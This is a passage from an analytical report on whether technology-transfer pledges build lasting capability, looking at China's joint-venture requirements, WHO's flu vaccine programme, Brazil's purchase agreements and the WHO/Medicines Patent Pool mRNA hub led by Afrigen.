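China was changing in many other ways, and a before-and-after comparison of one country can easily mix up their effects. Jiang and colleagues tested falling tariffs and the sale of state companies, and neither explained the rise. They allow that China's growing importance as a centre of technology may have helped. Pressure to share also continued. To show this, Choi and Shin (2025), in *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?*, quote what some executives told the journalist Patrick McGee, that "voluntary is the new mandatory".

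These figures also cover joint ventures of every kind, including those that foreign companies chose freely. The value of compulsion depends on how much more local companies learn from a joint venture than from the wholly owned factory the investor might otherwise have built, and estimates of that difference have changed. *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, by Jiang and colleagues (May 2018), put the spillovers from joint ventures at perhaps twice those from wholly owned investment. Their summary the next February, *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology*, put the two at about equal, each responsible for around 10 per cent of Chinese companies' productivity growth. The revised text of the full study gives joint ventures about 5 per cent. Estimates that shift this much with the method give a host country little reason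 to insist on joint ventures for the sake of other companies in the industry, though the estimated gain to the local partner has held up better.

### A larger estimate from patents

In *How do Multinational Firms Impact China's Technology?*, Ma and Zhang (2023) credit China's demands with much more. They built a mathematical model of China and the rest of the world and fitted it to production and patent data for 2000 to 2015. They tracked technology capital, the know-how that a company builds up through research and can use in several places at once. They estimate that without China's policy of requiring transfers, its technology capital would have been 27.3 per cent smaller and its GDP 2.9 per cent smaller. Without the foreign companies and what others learn from them, the losses would have been 36.2 and 6.4 per cent.

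This is hard to compare with the 8.3 per cent for cars. Bai and colleagues measured how much more a partner learned than another Chinese carmaker did, which leaves out anything that all carmakers learned from the foreign presence. Ma and Zhang estimated the total for the whole economy, including technology that passed directly to Chinese companies. But they had to use a model, and the answer depends on how companies are assumed to respond when the policy disappears. I trust the car study more on whether the joint-venture rule led to any learning, and Ma and Zhang only for a rough idea of how much might have been at stake.

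Their patent data also show that little technology moved by formal means. Chinese companies bought or licensed only 3.5 per cent of the patents that foreign companies brought to China. Chinese patents cited the foreign companies' patents about half as often as they cited patents in general.

### When the partner stops trying

Foreign technology can also reduce how much technology the host's companies develop themselves. In Ma and Zhang's model, Chinese companies would have built up 13.2 per cent more technology of their own if the foreign companies had not come. Foreign competition cut their expected profits from research, and this outweighed what they learned. China still gained overall, because the foreign technology was worth more than the home-grown technology it displaced.

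The car industry has a similar history. Shanghai's state carmaker, SAIC, began its venture with Volkswagen in 1984 but launched its own Roewe brand only in 2006. FAW partnered with Volkswagen in 1991 and launched its Besturn brand, also in 2006. For most of that time the partners could live off the ventures' profits. They launched their own brands after the central government made this an explicit goal in 2004 and offered tax incentives for research. Geely and BYD, which Bai and colleagues class as having no foreign partner, had no such income.

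Sabrina Howell reached a harsher conclusion in her 2018 study of the industry. She found that joint ventures discouraged Chinese carmakers from upgrading their technology, and in her subtitle she called them a policy "that backfired". This need not contradict Bai and colleagues, because a partner can pick up some of a foreign carmaker's habits and make cars with fewer faults while putting off the expensive work of developing new technology. On the scale of capability, making a car more reliably is production, while developing a new engine is design. Howell's finding also fits Liu's contrast between cars and telephone switches, since the most successful switch makers had no foreign joint venture.

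### What the supplier's country loses

A supplier that agrees to share has presumably decided that the deal is worth it, but its competitors at home had no say. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* that American companies did worse in sales, jobs, investment and innovation in industries with more foreign investment in China. In their model, a leading American company gains from a joint venture through cheap labour, a new market and payment for its technology, but ignores the harm to smaller American companies once Chinese competitors improve.

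In this model, a ban on American joint ventures in China from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2 per cent and cut China's by 10.3 per cent. The leading American companies' profits would have fallen by 22 per cent, while American real wages would have risen by 2.9 per cent. Leading Chinese companies would have done more research, though not nearly enough to make up for the technology they lost. A ban that began in 2025 would instead lower American welfare by 0.7 per cent, according to Choi and Shin, because China has caught up so far that little technology is left to leak.

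The 10.3 per cent is a large benefit for a host, but it does not measure the effect of compulsion, because the ban removes every American venture, including those that companies would have formed without pressure. The model's American companies also choose only between exporting to China and forming a venture there, so it does not estimate what China would have learned if they had built their own factories.

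Losses of this kind eventually lead the supplier's government to intervene. The United States cited China's technology demands as a main reason for its 2018 tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars chip companies that take American subsidies from making certain investments in China. A country that depends on selling to the supplier's home market has to weigh such retaliation when it makes its demands.

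### A host without China's market

The Chinese evidence shows that joint ventures can teach a local partner something, that this takes about a decade, and that much of the learning happens when people change jobs. It doesn't show whether foreign companies would accept the same terms in a small, poor country, because every study described here looks at companies that came to China, an unusually attractive market. Chinese buyers bought 24.7 million new passenger vehicles in 2017, and the country accounted for a third of world car production and sales.

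Suppose a supplier expects a local partner to become a competitor one day and cost it $100 million a year in lost sales. A market that earns it $1 billion a year would still be well worth entering, but if the market earns it only $50 million, the supplier will either refuse or send technology too old to be worth copying. A small host can best respond that its companies are far from becoming competitors, so the supplier has less to fear. Choi and colleagues found that American companies were more likely to form ventures in China where the technology gap was wide. But a partner that far behind may be unable to absorb the technology.

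That would be a problem in many poor countries, because investors in China picked partners that were already strong. If a country has only two or three capable companies in an industry, they may be the only candidates, leaving no one to compete with them. China's car industry had 48 companies making more than 10,000 vehicles each in 2014, so a partner that relied on its venture faced competition from others that did not. Engineers who left a venture could also work for many other carmakers. In a country with one foreign factory and no local competitor, an engineer who left might have to change industries or move abroad.

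Ma and Zhang found that the harder China pressed for transfers, the less willing foreign companies were to bring technology there. They estimate that China would gain from subsidising foreign companies' production or research, even after paying for the subsidy, because other companies learn from that work. A poor government may not have the money for this. Without requiring foreign companies to give up half their shares, it can more easily make sure that contracts do not stop workers from changing employers, and help local companies qualify as suppliers.

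Evidence from smaller host countries might confirm or overturn this, but there is very little. Jiang and colleagues note that India, Mexico, Turkey, Nigeria and Malaysia have used joint-venture requirements, and that hardly anyone has measured the effects systematically. UNCTAD's assessment of the Indian requirement, for example, relied on the investments of two Japanese motorcycle companies.

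## Does the capability last without a buyer? Evidence from vaccine factories

A factory that has learned to make a product can lose the ability if it gets too few orders. The second dispute about capacity-building pledges is whether capability lasts without a committed buyer. Lall's followers can argue that people keep what they learn and that a determined host country will find new work for them. Others think the host country needs an assured purchase, a commitment by a government or agency to buy what a new local producer makes, because an idle plant loses its staff and suppliers.

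The successful telecoms producers had buyers, so their cases can't show whether a capability lasts without one. Korea Telecom bought the switches it had paid to develop, and Chinese officials pressed operators to buy local ones. Vaccines are a better test, because several countries learned to make them without anyone promising to buy them.

### From egg to vial

Most flu vaccine is still made using hens' eggs. Workers inject the chosen strain of virus into fertilised eggs, let it multiply for several days, then harvest and purify it. For most flu vaccines they also kill the virus. The result is the active substance, which manufacturers call bulk. In the next stage, fill and finish, workers mix the bulk to the right strength, put it into vials or syringes under sterile conditions, and label and pack them. Laboratories test the vaccine during production, and the national regulator has to approve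 it.

Filling vials is skilled work, but a plant that only fills depends on another manufacturer for bulk vaccine, much as the phone factory in Algiers depended on kits. On the four-level scale, a filling plant has learned to operate and maintain a technology, while a plant that makes its own bulk vaccine has learned to produce. *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019* (Sparrow, Wood and colleagues, 2021) left out three manufacturers because they only filled and packed.

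A plant that makes bulk vaccine in eggs is hard to leave idle. It needs one to three eggs per dose (Delfino, Borgo and colleagues, 2026, *From Global Insights to Local Action*), so a plant making 20 million doses a year needs 20 to 60 million eggs from specialised farms. If it stops ordering, the farms will find other customers. It also cannot easily switch to another product, because little else is grown in eggs on that scale.

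### WHO's flu vaccine programme

When the H5N1 strain of bird flu re-emerged in Southeast Asia in the mid-2000s, almost all the world's flu vaccine factories were in rich countries. In 2006 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a ten-year plan to prevent a vaccine shortage in a pandemic. The plan aimed to get more people vaccinated against seasonal flu, expand production in developing countries and encourage research into better vaccines.

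The first two aims depended on each other. A seasonal dose usually protects against three strains of flu and a pandemic dose against one, so a factory can make roughly three times as many pandemic doses from the same amount of active substance. A country with a busy seasonal factory can therefore use it to make pandemic vaccine when needed. But if few people get a seasonal vaccine, the factory is mostly idle until a pandemic comes.

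The United States paid for most of the programme, and Canada, Japan and Britain also contributed (Nannei and Goldin, 2018, *Maintaining Sustainable Production of Influenza Vaccine to Promote Pandemic Preparedness*). Grohmann, Francis and colleagues, who served on the expert group that advised WHO, describe how the programme worked in *Challenges and successes for the grantees and the Technical Advisory Group* (2016). The group scored manufacturers' proposals on criteria such as the project plan, staffing and budget, then inspected the winners' sites and read their quarterly reports.

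WHO gave about $50 million in total, nearly all of it to 14 manufacturers. It funded the first six in 2007, in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Thailand and Viet Nam. In 2009 it added five more, in Egypt, Iran, South Korea, Romania and Serbia. Manufacturers in Kazakhstan and South Africa followed in 2011, and one in China in 2013. Ten of the 14 were public bodies.

Few of the manufacturers had made flu vaccine before, and most had no foreign company to teach them. WHO therefore set up a training centre at the Netherlands Vaccine Institute, which developed a small-scale production process they could copy. Two American universities also ran courses. Sharing the know-how was much easier because the basic egg-based process was decades old and largely free of patents. WHO later set up a similar centre for mRNA vaccines, a newer technology that private companies control more tightly.

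The grants were small compared with the nearly $1 billion that governments and other funders added, most of which the manufacturers spent on buildings and equipment. The hosts made pledges too, with the manufacturers promising WHO 10 per cent of their output in a pandemic.

### Nine approvals and six producers

Nine of the 14 manufacturers got at least one flu vaccine approved. By October 2022, only six were making seasonal vaccine (Nannei, Nicholson and Chadwick, 2022, *Sustainable vaccine production and pandemic preparedness*). The manufacturers in Egypt and Iran never finished their transfers.

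Nine approvals, a 64 per cent success rate, is a respectable result for a difficult product. In a review of 73 earlier vaccine transfers of all kinds, 29 (40 per cent) had led to a nationally licensed product. But some of the nine approvals were for vaccines with no regular market. By 2018 the grantees had licensed eight pandemic vaccines and only three seasonal ones.

Capacity grew less than WHO's advisers expected. In 2016 Grohmann and colleagues forecast that the programme's manufacturers would be able to make more than 1.1 billion pandemic doses a year by 2018/19. The 2022 figure was 675 million, about three-fifths of that. Delfino and colleagues credit the programme with raising capacity to about 900 million doses, also below the forecast. The forecast was based on the manufacturers' own plans and the advisers' opinions. The advisers got the pandemic figure by tripling expected seasonal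 output, so they in effect assumed that people would buy the seasonal vaccine.

The Serum Institute of India, a large private vaccine maker, did very well in the programme. It won approval for several seasonal and pandemic flu vaccines, and WHO certified some of them for purchase by United Nations agencies. But demand in India was low, because the country had no policy of vaccinating people against seasonal flu and few people bought the vaccine themselves. The 2016 forecast put the Serum Institute's capacity alone at more than 200 million pandemic doses a year. By 2023, all lower-middle-income countries together, including India, could make about 44 million.

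Delfino and colleagues report that several other manufacturers scaled down, mothballed their plants or closed them because they could not sell enough seasonal vaccine. Romania's producer had already paused by 2016.

WHO knew about the problem before the programme ended. Nannei, Goldin and colleagues (2016) surveyed 77 people in 28 countries, including staff at 11 of the 14 manufacturers, for *Stakeholders’ perceptions of 10 years of the Global Action Plan*. Respondents listed the failure to raise demand for seasonal vaccine among the plan's main shortcomings. Those from lower-middle-income countries ranked favouring local vaccines in government purchasing as the most important way to sustain local production. Respondents from high-income countries ranked it second to last, perhaps because their producers already had large markets.

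Also in 2016, WHO published a checklist for lasting production, *Considerations for sustainable influenza vaccine production in developing countries* (Nannei, Chadwick and colleagues). Its advice to governments included supporting local producers through long-term supply agreements. The advice was sensible, but WHO had begun assessing countries' policies only about four years earlier, when most of the manufacturers already had their grants.

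### What manufacturers and experts reported

The most detailed study of flu vaccine transfers, *Influenza Vaccine Technology Transfer* (2026), came out a decade later. Chadwick, Sparrow and colleagues contacted 59 manufacturers and found that 30 had taken part in a transfer. Thirteen of these answered a survey in 2023, as did ten experts who had worked on the WHO programme. The researchers then interviewed seven of the experts and people from eight of the manufacturers, and looked for published evidence on companies that had not replied.

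The manufacturers described 18 transfers, including private deals as well as WHO's. They had completed 15, two had ended early and one was still under way. Thirteen of the completed transfers led to an approved vaccine, on average about five years after the transfer began. In seven of the 18, the host learned only to fill and finish.

When asked what makes a transfer succeed, participants ranked government commitment to local production and purchasing first out of 17 factors. Adherence to regulatory standards came second and a viable local market third. Yet only three of the 11 transfers with data on government purchasing led to a dedicated purchasing agreement.

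The interviews help explain why a buyer matters so much. In two accounts, the supplier's effort depended on the local market, as it had in China. One manufacturer blamed the failure of its transfer partly on a supplier that offered little help, and thought the supplier would have behaved differently if the local market had been 60 million doses. Another supplier said it completed its transfer only because the host country had a market. An expert disagreed in part, saying that demand does not affect the quality of the transfer itself.

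After one manufacturer put its new vaccine on sale, the price of the imported one halved, to 20 cents below the manufacturer's own. The host country still gained because it could buy cheaper vaccine, much as Korea paid less for telephone switches once it could make them. But a government that bought the cheaper import every year would eventually lose the local producer, and perhaps the low price too.

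The study also has evidence that capability can last after production stops. An expert said one of the larger WHO grantees had stopped making flu vaccine but still had the technical ability and could restart fairly easily. In eight of the 11 transfers with data, manufacturers had used the skills or equipment to develop other flu vaccines, and some had used the skills for Covid vaccines. These benefits would not show up in a count of flu vaccine producers. However, trained staff often leave for competitors, and nobody appears to have tested whether the grantee that stopped production could restart.

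Successful manufacturers were probably more likely to take part in the study, as Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge. All the respondents were describing their own work, some of it from 20 years earlier, and some of the researchers work for WHO, which ran the programme. The completion rate is therefore probably too high. The ranking of government commitment is more credible because it fits what happened to the WHO grantees, though manufacturers who sell to governments have a reason to ask for more purchasing.

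Far less is known about the promises companies and governments made during the Covid pandemic. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity, counted 112 commitments to transfer vaccine technology, 18 of them in Africa, but it has no data on their outcomes.

### Where the world can make flu vaccine

WHO regularly estimates how much flu vaccine the world could make if every factory ran at full scale. The latest estimate, *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2023* by Taaffe, Goldin and colleagues, identified 32 manufacturers with 41 bulk factories in 19 countries. Twenty manufacturers gave updated information, and the researchers filled the gaps mainly with answers from 2019. They estimated annual capacity at 1.53 billion seasonal doses, which could be converted to 4.13 billion to 8.26 billion pandemic doses, depending on how much active substance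 each dose needs.

The table shows how unevenly this capacity is spread across countries. The 2023 capacity shares come from *Global season flu vaccine production stable since 2019*, a summary by CIDRAP, an American infectious-disease centre, and the population shares come from Sparrow and colleagues.

| Country income group | Share of world population (2019) | Share of seasonal capacity (2023) | Share of pandemic capacity (2023) |
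|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 68.9% | 79.8% |
| Upper-middle | 37% | 29.6% | 19.7% |
| Lower-middle | 38% | 1.55% | 0.53% |
| Low | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Africa had no bulk flu vaccine factory. South Africa's Biovac, one of the WHO grantees, had planned only to fill containers with imported flu vaccine.

Factories are mostly built where the buyers are. High-income and upper-middle-income countries used 97 per cent of the roughly 760 million seasonal doses the world bought in 2022. Factories could have made about twice that total, so a new producer enters a market with plenty of spare capacity and competes with companies that paid for their plants long ago. Demand has not been growing quickly either. IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug companies, counted 679 million doses distributed in 2023, fewer than in previous years.

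All these capacity figures describe what factories could produce if nothing went wrong. They assume, for example, that there would be enough eggs even if the pandemic also killed poultry. Shafira and McDonnell (2025), in *What We Know (and Don’t Know) About Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*, argue that planners should work through scenarios that include supply problems and staff readiness instead of relying on static counts. Of the 11 local flu vaccine makers surveyed for *Sustaining Local Production of Influenza Vaccines* (2025), only one had taken part in a pandemic simulation exercise, and none had an advance purchase agreement for pandemic vaccine.

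### Aspen's filling lines

Covid created sudden demand for vaccine factories in Africa. In November 2020 the South African drug company Aspen agreed to fill vials of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine at its plant in Gqeberha. The plant already made sterile medicines, and Aspen said it could fill up to 300 million doses a year.

Johnson & Johnson supplied the bulk vaccine from abroad. In June 2021 South Africa had to discard about two million doses that Aspen had filled, because the bulk vaccine came from an American factory with a contamination problem. Aspen was not at fault, but it had no other source.

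Aspen went further in March 2022, when it signed a licence to sell the vaccine across Africa under its own brand, Aspenovax. African leaders and WHO welcomed the deal as a step towards vaccine independence. But no orders came. Many African countries already had more donated vaccine than they could use, and demand for Covid vaccines was falling everywhere. Within months Aspen warned that it might have to use the production lines for something else.

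The African Union had earlier ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson, and Aspen was to fill many of them. Large orders had kept the plant busy while Johnson & Johnson was the seller. The licence allowed Aspen to sell the vaccine itself but did not provide any customers.

Aspen kept its filling skills. In August 2022 it agreed with the Serum Institute to make four routine vaccines for Africa, and in 2023 it agreed to fill insulin for the Danish company Novo Nordisk. Sterile filling is useful for many products, which makes it easier to keep than the ability to make flu vaccine in eggs. But Aspen had never made the bulk substance for the Covid vaccine, so it had less capability to lose than the WHO grantees that had learned to produce vaccine.

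### Brazil's purchases in return for technology

Brazil's government has gone furthest in tying its purchases to learning. The health ministry buys vaccines for a free national programme, largely from two public institutes, Butantan in São Paulo and Fiocruz in Rio de Janeiro. When Brazil wants a new vaccine, one of the institutes can sign an agreement with a foreign company. The ministry buys the vaccine through the institute for several years, and in return the company teaches the institute to make it, step by step. In 2009 Brazil began extending this approach to medicines through Productive Development Partnerships.

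Butantan signed an agreement of this kind for flu vaccine in 1999 with the company that is now Sanofi. Over more than a decade, it went from handling imported vaccine to filling vials with imported bulk, and then built a factory to make the bulk itself. According to Grohmann and colleagues, Butantan could make 136 million pandemic doses a year by 2015, which implies about 45 million seasonal doses. It has since supplied the national campaign with around 80 million doses a year.

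Butantan was also a WHO grantee, and it accounted for 432 million of the 1.1 billion pandemic doses in the 2016 forecast. Much of that capacity came from the deal with Sanofi and the ministry's orders. Brazil would probably have had it without WHO's money, so the programme added less to world capacity than the totals suggest.

Fiocruz moved much faster with AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. In September 2020 it agreed to buy enough bulk for about 100 million doses, with a commitment to transfer the technology later. The transfer contract followed in June 2021. Fiocruz delivered roughly 150 million doses that year, nearly all made from imported bulk. It delivered its first doses made from Brazilian bulk in February 2022.

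Brazil soon turned to other Covid vaccines and the ministry needed less of this one, so Fiocruz's new product lasted little longer than Aspen's. But Fiocruz still had a customer for its other vaccines, and it had learned a method it can use for other products. The government's promise to buy seems to work best when it covers an institution that makes many vaccines, because demand for any one of them may fall.

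Brazil's record does not prove that purchasing alone sustained the capability. Both institutes date from around 1900, and Fiocruz has made yellow fever vaccine since the 1930s. They had the absorptive capacity that many of the WHO grantees lacked. Brazil also has more than 200 million people, so its orders are large enough to interest a foreign company. Aspen had plenty of industrial experience but no comparable customer.

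### What an assured purchase costs

A simple example shows why volume is so important. The costs here are invented, but the price is real. Suppose a factory costs $20 million a year to keep open, however much it makes, and each dose needs $1 of materials. If the factory makes 20 million doses, each costs $2. If it makes 4 million, each costs:

1 + (20 ÷ 4) = $6.

The median price of a standard three-strain flu vaccine for adults in lower-middle-income countries was $3.54 in 2022, according to Taaffe and colleagues. To match that price, the factory has to sell

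20 ÷ (3.54 − 1) ≈ 7.9 million doses a year.

The flu vaccine makers in Chadwick and colleagues' study had a median capacity of 6 million doses, so many may have struggled to compete even at full capacity.

If the government buys the 4 million doses anyway, it pays $2.46 more per dose than it would for imports, or about $9.8 million more a year. The extra money keeps open a factory that could make about 60 million pandemic doses in a year, three times its seasonal capacity. Supporters see the extra cost as an insurance premium. In a pandemic, countries with factories may keep their doses, as several did with Covid vaccines, and import prices don't reflect that risk.

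Critics can reply that the same money might save more lives if the ministry spent it on cheaper imports or on other diseases. A country could also try to protect itself by reserving doses abroad, or by relying on the share of output that manufacturers promise WHO under its rules for sharing pandemic viruses. The case for flu vaccine factories is particularly doubtful because the next pandemic may require a different technology. One expert told Chadwick and colleagues that countries interested in preparedness should choose something more versatile than egg-based production.

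A guaranteed customer can also make a producer complacent. India's telephone switches, for instance, fell behind despite government backing. A purchase agreement can reduce this risk by requiring the price to fall and new production steps to move to the host by set dates, as Brazil's medicine partnerships aim to do. But the ministry must be willing to stop buying when a partner misses a date. Brazil suspended a number of these partnerships in 2019, so its promises to buy have limits too.

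The evidence suggests that manufacturers could learn to make vaccines without a buyer, since nine WHO grantees won approval and few had a firm commitment from one. Keeping a production line running without a buyer was much harder. People's skills lasted longer than the factories, especially where a company had other products to work on.

### New money for African factories

Donors have since tried to help with demand as well as supply. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator in June 2024. It offers African manufacturers up to $1.2 billion over ten years. A manufacturer can earn one payment when WHO prequalifies its vaccine, which allows United Nations agencies to buy it. It can then earn a payment on top of the price for each dose it sells through Gavi's purchasing system.

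The accelerator is closer to a subsidy than to an assured purchase, because a manufacturer still has to win the order. It will pay out at most $1.2 billion, and a company that fails to get a vaccine approved and sold receives nothing. This protects donors from paying for factories that open but never sell a vaccine, but manufacturers must finance a factory years before they can receive any of the money.

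The accelerator would also have done little for WHO's flu grantees, because Gavi does not buy seasonal flu vaccine and a manufacturer making only that would have had no sales to reward. It will help most with vaccines that African children already get, which Gavi buys regularly and in large quantities.

Gavi also agreed in November 2026 to buy up to 1.5 million doses of a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, directly from the Serum Institute of India (allAfrica, *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access*, 2026). The purchase depends on trial results and regulatory approval. The Serum Institute already makes vaccines on a huge scale, so the commitment speeds up supply in an outbreak but does not create a new producer.

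Biovac will be an early test of whether the newer approach works better. In 2011 it won a WHO grant to fill flu vaccine. It is now building a plant in Cape Town that would raise its annual capacity to 500 million doses, helped by a $15 million loan from the African Development Bank (Burger, 2026, *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility*). The plant will start with an oral cholera vaccine and go on to polio, pneumonia and meningitis. Gavi pays for the world's emergency stockpile of cholera vaccine, so this time Biovac's first product has an established buyer. The plant should be ready by 2028, about four years into the ten-year accelerator.

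## Can know-how be transferred without the company that holds it?

In 2021 the World Health Organization and the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that negotiates licences for medicines, set out to teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines. The companies that had developed Covid mRNA vaccines would not share their technology, so a small South African company had to work out its own process and then teach it to the other manufacturers.

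Sceptics of capacity-building pledges think suppliers are reluctant teachers, so a willing substitute might do better, but the substitute first has to learn what the supplier knows. Hard bargaining does not help much, because a government can override a patent but cannot order engineers in another country to explain their work. Lall's followers are the most hopeful that know-how can be transferred without the supplier. They can point to Samsung, which learned to make memory chips from a bought design that nobody would explain to it. But Samsung had a lot of money and a product people wanted to buy.

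### Why the recipe is not enough

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for a harmless piece of a virus. The cells make that piece for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To target another disease, a manufacturer changes the instructions but keeps most of the production process. WHO's advisers chose the technology largely for this flexibility.

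Manufacturers start by growing bacteria that carry a ring of DNA containing the instructions for the mRNA. They mix this DNA with enzymes and chemical building blocks in a tank, where the enzymes copy it into mRNA, a step called in vitro transcription. They then remove the leftover DNA, enzymes and faulty copies. Bare mRNA breaks down quickly, so a machine mixes it with fatty molecules called lipids to form tiny protective particles. Finally, workers put the product into vials and freeze it.

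The published information about Moderna's vaccine gives its mRNA sequence and its lipids, but not a working factory process. Engineers still have to find out how fast to mix the ingredients, how to purify each batch without destroying it and which faults matter. They also need tests to check, for example, whether the mRNA is intact and how much of it is inside the lipid particles. Without reliable tests, a factory cannot tell a good batch from a bad one, and a regulator has no reason to trust what it makes.

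The same problem arises with older vaccines, but it is easier to find someone to teach the process. The WHO vaccine official Martin Friede said of its earlier influenza programme that "the world is full of retired people used to making influenza vaccines". By contrast, hardly anyone outside a few companies had made an mRNA vaccine on a large scale.

### Afrigen's copy of a Moderna vaccine

WHO had wanted the original makers to do the teaching, according to *A passion to change the landscape and drive a renaissance*, an account of the programme's early days. *Our project, your problem?* (Herder and Benavides, 2024) is the most detailed study of what happened next, and draws on interviews with 35 people and the programme's contracts. Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and CureVac all declined to take part. "They didn't even want to talk," said Petro Terblanche, the head of Afrigen Biologics, the Cape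 Town company that WHO chose in June 2021 to develop the process.

Afrigen had two South African partners. Biovac, an established vaccine producer, would scale up the process, and the South African Medical Research Council would organise research. Within six months Afrigen had made its own version of a Covid vaccine, AfriVac 2121. Afrigen copied the composition of Moderna's vaccine from public information but designed the manufacturing process itself.

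Afrigen had a good deal of help. A laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg designed the DNA ring. The Vaccine Research Center, part of the US National Institutes of Health, shared its knowledge and trained Afrigen's scientists on site. The Center had helped Moderna develop the original vaccine, so the programme had access to some of the people who knew the technology. Afrigen also bought a machine for making the lipid particles from a Canadian company, which supplied a ready-made lipid mix for it. It later switched to a machine that was simpler and cheaper to run, to suit its partners' budgets.

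AfriVac 2121 shows that a capable company can reproduce a new vaccine on a small scale without the original manufacturer, but not that it could do so alone. Public laboratories knew much of the underlying science and were free to share it. The original manufacturers held most of the experience of making the vaccine in bulk, so Afrigen and Biovac had to build up that experience themselves.

### Fifteen partners and three packages

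Companies usually transfer technology to one recipient at a time, but the programme transfers a single process to 15 manufacturers, including Biovac, each in a different country. Of the other 14, five are in Africa (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Tunisia), five in Asia (Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam), two in Latin America (Argentina and Brazil) and two in Eastern Europe (Serbia and Ukraine). WHO's regional office chose the Latin American partners. Elsewhere, WHO accepted every applicant that had its government's support and no technical problems. Some partners already sold several vaccines, while others had never fully developed one.

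The partners receive technical documents, training and practical demonstrations, then help setting up the process in their own plants. The Medicines Patent Pool argues in its guide to the programme that it would waste money for each partner to develop its own process, especially as some may not be able to. The three packages described in the guide differ mainly in the volume of the tank in which the enzymes make mRNA.

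| Package | What the partner receives | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The research version of the process, for developing new vaccines as far as early trials | Up to 1 litre |
| 2a | A version improved for industrial use, for adapting to diseases other than Covid | Enough for early trials |
| 2 | The scaled-up process for a Covid vaccine | Up to 10 litres |

A litre goes a long way. Suppose, in round numbers, that each litre yields 4 grams of mRNA, that half is lost in purification and filling, and that a dose contains 50 micrograms. One litre then makes:

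2 grams ÷ 50 micrograms = 40,000 doses.

A 10-litre run would make 400,000 doses, which is plenty for an early trial, but a country would need 150 such runs to give 60 million people one dose each.

Package 1, the smallest, could build the most advanced capability. A partner that uses it to develop a vaccine for a local disease has reached the level of designing, even if it never makes more than a few thousand doses. A partner that takes package 2 learns to produce someone else's vaccine in quantity. In a pandemic a country would need both abilities, and having one does not guarantee the other.

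### What the programme had achieved by late 2026

Afrigen developed the production process and 14 analytical methods, the tests that show whether a batch is good. The Patent Pool says studies in mice, rats, hamsters and monkeys showed that Afrigen's vaccine, AfriVac 2121, was safe and effective in animals. A laboratory in Marseille ran the hamster studies. The Patent Pool's chair, Marie-Paule Kieny, told Herder and Benavides that nobody would have believed Afrigen if it had judged its own vaccine.

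The programme stopped clinical development of AfriVac 2121, so no trial will show how well the vaccine works in people. Demand for Covid vaccines had collapsed, and a large trial of another one would have been hard to justify. But the decision left the programme without a product to take through regulatory approval, the usual proof that a manufacturer can make a vaccine reliably. The largest package still centres on that Covid vaccine. The Patent Pool says Biovac can use the animal data and the process to scale up as planned, and that partners can adapt the process to other diseases with limited extra work. No partner has yet tested that claim with an approved vaccine.

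In May 2026 South Africa's regulator certified that Afrigen's plant meets good manufacturing practice, the international quality standard for medicines. *Failure was Never an Option* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that it was the first plant in Africa certified to make experimental biological products for Phase I and II trials, the early trials in people. The certificate is strong evidence of Afrigen's capability because it comes from an outside inspector. It does not cover commercial-scale production, and Biovac was still scaling up the process in October.

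Afrigen therefore acquired its capabilities in an unusual order, designing a process before it could produce in quantity. This fits Lall's warning against treating the levels of capability as a fixed sequence. But Afrigen is the teacher in this programme, so whether the transfer works depends on what the other manufacturers can do.

Official accounts of their progress are hard to reconcile. WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme* says that the first transfer, to Biovac, was completed in September 2024 and that three more partners received technology that year. In June 2025 the Medicines Patent Pool (2025) announced that the programme had enabled all 15 partners to receive "foundational mRNA technology". In the same announcement, Terblanche said that Afrigen had "successfully progressed with the technology transfer to eight partners". According to the Patent Pool's guide, the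 programme had completed four transfer demonstrations by October 2026. It planned three more by the end of the year and six by the middle of 2027.

The number seems to fall from 15 to four because the two statements count different things. The announcement did not define "foundational", but the count of 15 probably covers partners that had received documents and basic training. Afrigen had given most of the manufacturers a three-day course by the time Herder and Benavides finished their study. Terblanche's eight were presumably partners whose transfers were under way. A demonstration is a later, more practical step in which a partner's staff see the process work.

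These are all outputs. The Patent Pool's guide warns that its four demonstrations do not mean the partners have finished setting up production. A better measure would be the number of partners that have made a batch in their own plant, with their own staff, and passed all 14 tests. Neither WHO nor the Patent Pool publishes that number.

Some partners did describe outcomes at a meeting in Brussels in October 2025, which the Medicines Patent Pool (2025) summarised. Argentina's Sinergium said it had trained staff, tests and a facility but needed money for early research. India's Biological E said it was using the technology to scale up commercial manufacturing. Serbia's Torlak Institute reported promising results. Partners hoping for further support have reasons to sound confident, and several already had long experience with other vaccines. Still, their accounts suggest that the stronger partners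 have absorbed a good deal of the know-how.

### A later and smaller second phase

The Brussels meeting launched a second phase, planned for 2026 to 2030. Its goal was self-sustaining manufacturing in at least ten countries, with capacity for up to 1.9 billion doses in a pandemic. The Patent Pool's guide now dates the second phase from 2027 to 2030 and extends the first to the end of 2026.

The guide also puts the second phase's "revised funding requirement" at €25 million in aid, not all of which donors have committed. That is about €6 million a year, or roughly €400,000 for each partner if divided equally. The money is meant for coordination, finding products to make, attracting investors and some training. Partners and their backers would have to pay for factories and clinical trials from other sources.

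Funding for the first phase was modest for such an ambitious plan. By 2024 donors had committed $117 million and paid $89 million. The South African consortium received 73 per cent, which left about $2 million for each of the other 14 partners. The programme's funding was enough to teach a process but hardly enough to bring a vaccine to market.

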